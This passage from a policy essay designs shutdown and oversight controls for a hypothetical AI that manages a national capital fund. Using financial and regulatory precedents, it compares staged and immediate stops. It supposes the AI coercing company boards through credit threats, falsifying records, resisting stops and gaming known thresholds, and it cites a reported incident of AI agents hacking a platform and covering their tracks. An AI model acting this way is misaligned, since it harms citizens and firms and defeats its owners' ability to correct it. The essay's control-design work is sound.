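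Boards usually decide whether a company buys shares or lends money, so the AI influences those decisions mainly by electing directors. Taking away only its votes on buying shares or lending would leave that influence in place. If it also lost its votes on directors, mergers and new shares, it would have little left to vote on beyond the accounts, the auditor and the dividend. It would be simpler to switch all voting to the default votes whenever the owners stop trading or lending because they distrust the AI. They could leave its votes alone if the cause was clearly mechanical, such as a broken price feed.

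The link from voting to lending is more urgent because a threat to withhold credit works quickly. Farah Manufacturing's board gave way to such a threat within a day. Electing a new board takes weeks because the company has to call a meeting and give notice, and people can read the agenda in the meantime.

Stopping all lending would remove the threat but hurt the firms that the owners were trying to protect. The European Commission found a better arrangement in 2021, when the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought GRAIL, which develops cancer tests, before the Commission had finished investigating the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to let an independent manager run GRAIL solely in GRAIL's interest, to keep paying for GRAIL's operation and development, and to deal with GRAIL only at arm's length (European Commission, 2021). Later measures kept the duty to fund GRAIL in force until Illumina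 had unwound the purchase, with possible fines of up to 10 per cent of Illumina's yearly turnover, according to Vanderhulst, in *European Commission requires Illumina to unwind its acquisition of GRAIL*. The EU's Court of Justice eventually ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, but the ruling did not concern how the separation worked.

Illumina had to keep funding GRAIL, so it could not punish GRAIL's manager by cutting off the money. The owners of a national capital fund could similarly make every loan renewal automatic when they stopped the AI's voting, so that the AI could not threaten to refuse renewals. The substitute operator would handle new loans.

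| If the owners stop | They should also | They can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Switch to default votes; ban loans for buying shares | Other lending, payments |
| Voting | Make renewals automatic; send new loans to the substitute; ban share lending and sales of large blocks | Small trades, payments |
| Lending | Switch to default votes; ban purchases of new bonds and shares | Small trades, payments |
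| Payments | Keep dividends at last year's level | Everything else |

The owners would also need to end the AI's private contact with company boards, whichever power they stopped. A director who expects the AI to regain its powers in a month may do what it asks even while it can't vote or lend.

### When only the voting looks wrong

South Korea's courts have examined one suspicious vote by a national fund. In 2015 two companies in the Samsung group, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, planned to merge. The National Pension Service was Samsung C&T's largest single shareholder, with 11.21 per cent. The American hedge fund Elliott, another large shareholder, argued that the terms badly undervalued Samsung C&T, and it took the Korean government to arbitration over the merger. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2018-51 Award* describes the dispute in detail.

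The pension service had an outside committee for difficult votes. Its nine members were scholars and experts recommended by the government, business groups and unions, among others, according to The Korea Times (2015). A few weeks earlier, the committee had opposed a similar merger in another business group. But the pension service's investment managers decided which votes to refer to the committee, and they did not refer this one, although the committee's chairman asked them to. Eight of the 12 managers then voted for the merger.

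Korean courts later found that the health minister had abused his authority by pressing the fund's investment chief to secure a vote in favour. They also found that the fund's research team had fabricated figures for the merger's gains. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2022. Each man received two and a half years in prison, as The Asia Business Daily's *‘Samsung Merger Support Pressure’ Moon Hyung-pyo and Hong Wan-seon Sentenced* reports.

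The merger needed two-thirds of the votes at Samsung C&T's meeting and got 69.53 per cent. The pension service voted in favour and cast 13.23 per cent of the votes. Assuming no other votes changed, support would have fallen to 56.3 per cent if it had voted against. If a stop had suspended its votes, the merger would have got 64.9 per cent of the remaining votes and still failed. A stop on voting can therefore decide a result, which is a reason to publish the default votes in advance.

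The pension service is still trying to recover its losses. On 19 March 2026, more than ten years after the vote, a Seoul court held the first hearing in the service's claim against Samsung C&T, Samsung chairman Jay Y. Lee and seven others, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Organized Succession" vs. "No Illegality or Loss"*. Samsung's side argues that a criminal court has already rejected the claims.

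Experts also disagree about how much the vote cost the pension service. It held 11.2 per cent of Samsung C&T and 4.8 per cent of Cheil, so its gain on Cheil offset part of its loss on Samsung C&T. Elliott's expert calculated that it lost a net 6.4 cents for every dollar that the terms shifted from Samsung C&T's shareholders to Cheil's. Korea's experts replied that both share prices had risen on the announcement, which suggested that investors expected the merger to create value.

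The same calculation gives zero for the illustrative fund. It owns 60 per cent of every firm, so if two of them merge on unfair terms, it gains as much from one as it loses from the other. Only the private shareholders win or lose. The fund's returns would look normal, so its owners could not rely on them to reveal bad votes of this kind.

Suppose that in April the AI fund manager votes to replace one director at each of 40 companies, and somebody notices that 31 of the new directors used to work for the same consulting firm. The AI's trades, loans and payments all look sound.

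To stop the AI voting, the owners would cancel its voting login, withdraw every vote that companies had not yet counted and switch to the default votes. At the 40 companies, the default would make things worse because it reappoints the existing directors, who now include the suspicious ones, so a trustee would have to decide those votes. In many countries an owner with 60 per cent can call a new meeting and remove a director, so the trustee could still reverse the elections but could not undo anything the new directors had already signed.

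During a stop, citizens' payments, margin calls and small trades could continue. So could loan renewals, as long as they had become automatic. Ordinary banks would decide on new loans.

The owners should first check the AI's contact with the 40 companies, including messages about credit. A record of refused loans would not be enough, since Farah Manufacturing's banks never had to refuse one. The owners should also monitor what the new directors do, especially any purchase of another company, any loan to one and any contract with the consulting firm. They should take complaints from private shareholders seriously and look for breaks with past practice. In Korea, for example, the managers decided the Samsung vote themselves only weeks after referring a similar one.

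There might be an innocent explanation, such as the consulting firm training good directors or the AI working from one recruiter's list. Investigators could give a copy of the AI the same candidates with their former employers removed. If it chose the same people, their other qualifications might explain the votes. If it chose different people, the firm's name had mattered, and investigators could ask why. A copy that recognised the test might behave differently, so the result alone would not settle the question.

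A false alarm that stopped the AI from voting would do fairly little harm. Most companies would keep their directors for another year, and some useful mergers would have to wait. Korea's experience also suggests that people outside the fund's management should be able to raise the alarm. Since 2018, any three members of the pension service's outside committee have been able to have a vote referred to the committee if they think it matters, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The managers therefore no longer control which votes the committee sees.

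### What separation costs

Separating the four powers would cause few problems while the AI is running normally. One system could still plan them together and send its instructions through four channels. During a partial stop, however, different people would take over different powers, and their decisions may conflict.

A steelmaker that needs 200 million to survive could fail even though everyone involved follows sensible rules. Its bank can extend the old loan but has no authority to make a new one this large. The trustee who votes the fund's shares would approve an issue of new shares, but with trading stopped, nobody can buy them for the fund. A caretaker like the one described earlier could bring these people together and make an exception. But the caretaker would then have some say over every power, which the separation was meant to prevent, so the exceptions should be small, public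 and rare.

Decisions would also take longer. If the bank, the trustee and the trading staff each needed three working days and acted one after another, a rescue would take nine working days, and some small firms would run out of cash before then.

Separating the four powers also means having more than one login to protect. Suppose each login has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. With a single login for everything, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the whole fund. With four logins, the chance of losing at least one rises to 3.9 per cent, but a thief would usually get only one power. That seems worthwhile, although a thief with the voting login could do a great deal of harm.

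The stops can also fail. If each works 99 times in 100, all four will work only about 96 times in 100. The owners would therefore want to test each stop regularly and to have one command that triggers all four, like the single decision EU rules expect of trading firms.

The hardest problem with separate stops is working out which powers a fault affects. If one AI runs all four, bad voting may be the first visible sign of a fault that affects them all. Using a different AI for each power would make a shared fault less likely but not rule it out, and the four systems would have to coordinate every day.

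The owners could compare the cost of stopping too much with the cost of stopping too little. Suppose they think there is one chance in five that the strange votes come from a general fault. On the earlier guesses, three months of automatic loan renewals would cost about 1.25 billion in bad loans, so two weeks would cost about 190 million. If a faulty AI could do 5 billion of damage through lending in those two weeks, automatic renewals would prevent 1 billion of damage on average. They would be worth having even if the chance were only 4 per cent.

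The 5 billion is a guess, but the result would hold for much smaller figures, because extending loans for two weeks costs so little. With a default this inexpensive, the owners can take the power away on slight suspicion. No fixed rule can decide on new loans, however, so if the banks could not cope with the extra work, the owners might let the AI go on proposing them while people approved each one. That would be reasonable if the owners had traced the strange votes to a single recruiter's list and confirmed this without the AI's help, but hard to defend while the cause was unknown.

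## Should a stop come all at once or in stages?

The owners must also decide how quickly to suspend the powers they have chosen to stop. A trading desk's supervisor cancels every order at once. The owners of a national capital fund could instead use a staged stop, which tightens or loosens in steps they agreed on in advance.

### Five stages

No fund uses the steps below. They combine the limits, default votes and substitutes described earlier.

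| Stage | What the AI can still do | What triggers it | What must happen before going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Trade, vote, lend and pay up to lower limits, but not refuse a loan renewal | One unexplained breach of a limit, or records that differ from the depositary's | People confirm the explanation without the AI's help, and ten working days pass without another breach |
| No new commitments | Carry out existing contracts | No explanation after two working days, or another breach | Someone fixes the cause and tests the repair |
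| Maintenance only | Draft lists for people to check, while fixed rules run the fund | The fault affects several powers, or nobody can tell which | The repaired AI matches the staff on a sample of decisions |
| Substitutes in charge | Answer questions | The stop has lasted a month and firms need new credit | The AI's proposals match the staff's for a month |
| Full disconnection | Nothing | False records, secret messages to company boards, or resistance to an earlier stage | The owners approve the AI again, as if hiring a new manager |

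Restrictions on the fund should be easier to tighten than to loosen. Any senior person on duty could move it to a stricter stage, while going back would take two approvals and happen one stage at a time. Similarly, the guardian of Compound's lending program can suspend functions immediately but cannot restore them.

The stop also needs a deadline, or it could last as long as Libya's freeze. But if the stop lapsed automatically, a faulty AI would get its powers back just by waiting. The owners could instead vote every three months on whether to restart the AI, replace it or continue the stop. They would have to state whether the original cause still applied.

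### How British rules limit disruption

Britain's financial regulators already make firms decide how long their customers could go without a service. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) contains the rules for banks, insurers, exchanges and the largest investment firms, among others. Each firm must identify the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to its customers or put the financial system at risk. For each service, it must then set an impact tolerance, which is the point at which the harm would first become intolerable.

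Firms have to consider each service separately. In the FCA's example, using an online mortgage account and banking by telephone are two services, while "the provision of mortgages" is a collection of services. Lending by a national capital fund would likewise be too broad for a single limit. Credit lines can stop for only a few days, but loans for new projects can stop for several months, so each would need its own limit.

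The British rules cover the services that customers receive. Internal processes such as payroll do not count as important services in themselves, but firms must record the people, technology and information that each service depends on. An AI fund manager would be recorded as technology. Switching it off would not break any limit as long as borrowers and citizens still got their money.

A limit also shows how long the owners can take to decide. If firms can do without their credit lines for three days, and the substitute banks need one day to take over, the owners have two days to decide. If the banks need three days, the owners must call them in as soon as they switch off the AI.

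Preparing takes much longer. The UK's operational resilience rules came into force in March 2022, a year after the FCA published them, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete their testing and investment, according to the FCA's *PS21/3 Building operational resilience*. Firms must be able to stay within their limits during a "severe but plausible" disruption, and regulators expect to hear from any firm that fails to do so, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*.

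Letting firms choose their own limits is a weakness, because a firm can choose one it already knows it can meet. A Bank of England official has asked payment system operators to consult their users more when setting their limits, according to PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*. A fund's owners could ask a sample of borrowers how long they would last without credit. The owners shouldn't leave the answer to the AI, because it would then be deciding how long it could safely be stopped.

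There are few precedents to copy for the economy as a whole. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set an expectation for how quickly the financial system should restore critical payments. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* says the committee is considering whether to do the same for other services. It has set no such expectation for lending or shareholders' votes.

### A year without the manager

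The illustrative fund can be used to compare a total freeze with a staged stop. The comparison rests on these assumptions, several of which are guesses:

- The stop begins on the first Monday in March. Citizens' next payment is due two weeks later.
- Loans of 0.8 billion fall due every working day, and the average loan is 2 million.
- In April, 600 firms hold their annual meetings each working day. All 50,000 firms hold one within the year.
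- During the freeze, the fund pays nothing, renews nothing and casts no votes. Half of the loans that fall due find another lender. The rest go into default, and the fund eventually loses a fifth of that money.
- One bank holds all the fund's hedges. It asks for collateral on the first day and ends the contracts on Thursday if nobody sends it, which costs the fund 0.3 billion.
- During the staged stop, the substitutes are ready and have enough cash. For the first month they extend every loan, which costs 2.5 per cent of the lending that falls due. People then take the decisions, and their mistakes cost 1 per cent.
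- The economy is otherwise healthy, and firms keep paying dividends. No firm fails because another has not paid it.
- The AI does no further damage after the first warning.

The staged stop begins on Monday with tighter limits. From Thursday, the AI can't make new commitments, and from the following Monday it only helps with maintenance. Substitutes take charge after a month, and the owners disconnect the AI completely after two months.

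| Time since the start | What has gone wrong in a total freeze | Loss from the freeze | State of the fund in a staged stop | Loss from the staged stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.8 billion of loans due; collateral not sent | Under 0.1 billion | Tighter limits; all obligations met | Under 0.1 billion |
| One week | 4 billion of loans due; hedges ended | 0.7 billion | No new commitments; all obligations met | 0.1 billion |
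| One month | 17 billion of loans due; one payment to citizens missed | 2 billion | Maintenance only; citizens paid | 0.4 billion |
| Two months | 33 billion of loans due; two payments missed; no vote at 12,600 annual meetings | 3.6 billion | Substitutes in charge; default votes cast | 0.6 billion |
| One year | 200 billion of loans due; 12 payments missed; no vote at 50,000 annual meetings | 20 billion | AI disconnected; people run the fund | 2.3 billion |

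A one-day freeze does almost no harm, because the fund can still send the collateral on Tuesday and renew Monday's loans a day late. By the end of the week, the bank has ended the hedges and the first borrowers are in default. After two months, about 8,300 loans are in default and citizens have gone without 20 billion. The fund still has that money, but some families needed it for food in March.

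The result does not depend much on how many firms find another lender. Even if firms replaced nine loans in ten, the freeze would cost about 1 billion after two months, compared with 0.6 billion for the staged stop. But if the substitutes were not ready, the staged stop would turn into a freeze as soon as the AI lost its powers.

The figures probably understate the harm a freeze would do. The assumptions rule out unpaid bills spreading from firm to firm, which happened within weeks in East Germany. The table also leaves out any losses from other shareholders taking over companies while the fund cannot vote.

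### The case for stopping everything at once

The comparison also assumes that the AI behaves well once the owners have noticed a fault. If it does not, every stage gives it more time to do damage. The earlier guess was that a faulty AI could cause 5 billion of damage through lending in two weeks, or 0.5 billion each working day. If tighter limits halved the daily damage, three days at that stage would cost 0.75 billion, more than the staged stop loses in its first two months.

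A hostile AI could also use the time between stages to falsify the fund's records. In July 2026, about 700 agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). If an AI fund manager tried to cover its tracks, it would know from the first stage that someone was looking.

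Stages also make it easier to delay. An official who fears causing a crisis will choose tighter limits over a full stop, and then wait. Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes looking for the fault while their program kept trading. The fund could counter this by moving to the next stage automatically unless someone explains the fault by a deadline.

A single stop is also easier to test, because the whole system is either on or off. With five stages plus normal running, each of the four powers has six possible settings, which would make 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations if the owners could set them independently. Nobody could rehearse them all, and Compound's reviewers found that suspending one function can unexpectedly block another.

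Microsoft wants its own models to stop immediately when told to. Its draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, Reuters reported. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A model that accepts shutdown would remove one danger, but a company cannot be sure the training has worked until it tries to stop the model.

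The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an emergency brake that does not rely on the model's cooperation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, he said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and the controls on what it can access should be outside the model. Nadella compared models to powerful employees, who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious.

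Nadella was writing about companies in general, where stopping a model mid-task may leave only a report unfinished. But another of his principles, that no important outcome should depend on a single model, would help the fund. An owner who followed only his advice about the brake could switch off the AI in a second and then have no other system ready to pay the citizens.

### Cutting off the AI while the fund carries on

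The arguments for an immediate stop are about the AI, but the damage from a freeze comes from stopping the fund. The owners can therefore, in Nadella's words, "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and stop the AI quickly but the fund slowly.

If they found false records on a Monday morning, they would cancel all of the AI's logins at once and end its contact with company boards. The fixed rules described earlier would take over within the hour, before any payment was late. Staff and outside banks would begin making new loans when firms needed them, perhaps after a month, and the owners would have about a year to choose a permanent manager.

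In the example, this would avoid the 0.75 billion of damage during the stage of tighter limits while still paying the fund's obligations. It would also be simpler to test, because one command disconnects the AI and the owners can rehearse taking over each function separately.

The substitutes would lack the AI's knowledge, which could be expensive if it had left complicated deals half finished. Investigators could question a copy of the AI that had no connection to the fund, and check its answers against the bank's or the borrower's own papers.

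The milder stages would still suit a mechanical fault, such as a broken price feed. But if nobody knew the cause of a problem, the owners should disconnect the AI first. With the substitutes ready, a false alarm lasting a week would cost about 0.1 billion.

### Would others act before the stop?

People who expect a stop may change their behaviour in ways that help bring it about. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted stock trading after a 5 per cent fall, a tighter threshold than other countries had used. Prices fell that far on two of the first four days, and China quickly abolished the breaker, according to MIT Sloan. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examines the two halts, on 4 and 7 January.

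Investors cannot sell during a halt, so someone who planned to sell tomorrow may sell today if a halt looks likely. These early sales push the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory how bringing trades forward could make prices move more. Traders may also switch to a smaller market, so a halt designed to calm one market could unsettle another.

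Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, as the price nears the threshold for a halt, it swings more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Their evidence from real markets supported the model. They found that the overall effect of circuit breakers on investors can be good or bad.

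China's experience fits the model but does not prove that the magnet effect caused the halts, because share prices might have fallen that far anyway. Hui Chen, who helped create the model, called the breaker "clearly not a successful experiment" but asked what caused the failure and whether a different design would have prevented it.

Nobody can withdraw money from a national capital fund the way investors can sell shares, so a rush before a stop would come mainly from the fund's borrowers and banks. A firm with 10 million of unused credit might see a 10 per cent chance of a freeze. If losing the credit would cost it 2 million, its expected loss is 200,000. Borrowing the whole amount for a month at 5 per cent a year costs only about 42,000, so the firm should borrow now. If it knows its credit line will keep working during a stop, it has no reason to borrow early.

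Banks might ask for more collateral at the first sign of trouble, unless the fund had shown that someone would keep paying them. An investor might buy 21 per cent of a company, hoping to control it once the fund stopped voting, but the default votes would prevent this. Directors who expected the fund to replace them in April might welcome a stop in March, because the default votes would keep them in office.

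*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical analysis of trading halts, finds that a trigger tied to how much prices swing has a weaker magnet effect than one tied to the price itself. The fund could instead tie its triggers to the AI's conduct, such as false records or breached limits, so that investors selling shares would not bring a stop closer. Someone who stood to gain from a stop could still try to cause one, for example by feeding the AI false data.

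The owners should publish the rules that apply during a stop, but they could keep the exact thresholds for starting one secret from the AI and the public, and let an independent auditor check them. If the AI knew the thresholds, it could break the rules while staying just below each limit.

### Would anyone use a stop that costs too much?

A stop protects the owners only if they would use it. Suppose they suspect a fault that could do 10 billion of damage in the next two months. A stop that costs *C* is worth using when *p* × 10 billion is more than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the fault is real. On the figures above, a two-month freeze costs 3.6 billion, so the owners should use it only if they are more than 36 per cent sure of the fault. A staged stop costs 0.6 billion, so it is worth using above 6 per cent.

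The real gap is wider because a freeze also leaves citizens unpaid. A government that causes this may lose the next election, so politicians might want to be nearly certain before ordering a freeze. An AI that understood this could misbehave while the evidence against it stayed weak, and the company that supplied it would have less reason to fix minor faults.

The owners could try to bind themselves with a law that automatically freezes the fund after a serious breach. People might believe the threat, but a false alarm would cause the harm the owners fear, and parliament could repeal the law in a day.

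The owners can make the threat of a stop more convincing by making a stop less disruptive. If people took over the fund for one week every quarter, citizens would see their payments arrive as usual, and the AI's supplier would know that the owners could manage without the AI. The threat would become less convincing if the owners cut the staff or stopped practising, even if the law and the switch stayed the same.

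A threat to freeze the whole fund for a day is still believable, because the freeze would cost almost nothing, but a threat to freeze it for two months is not.
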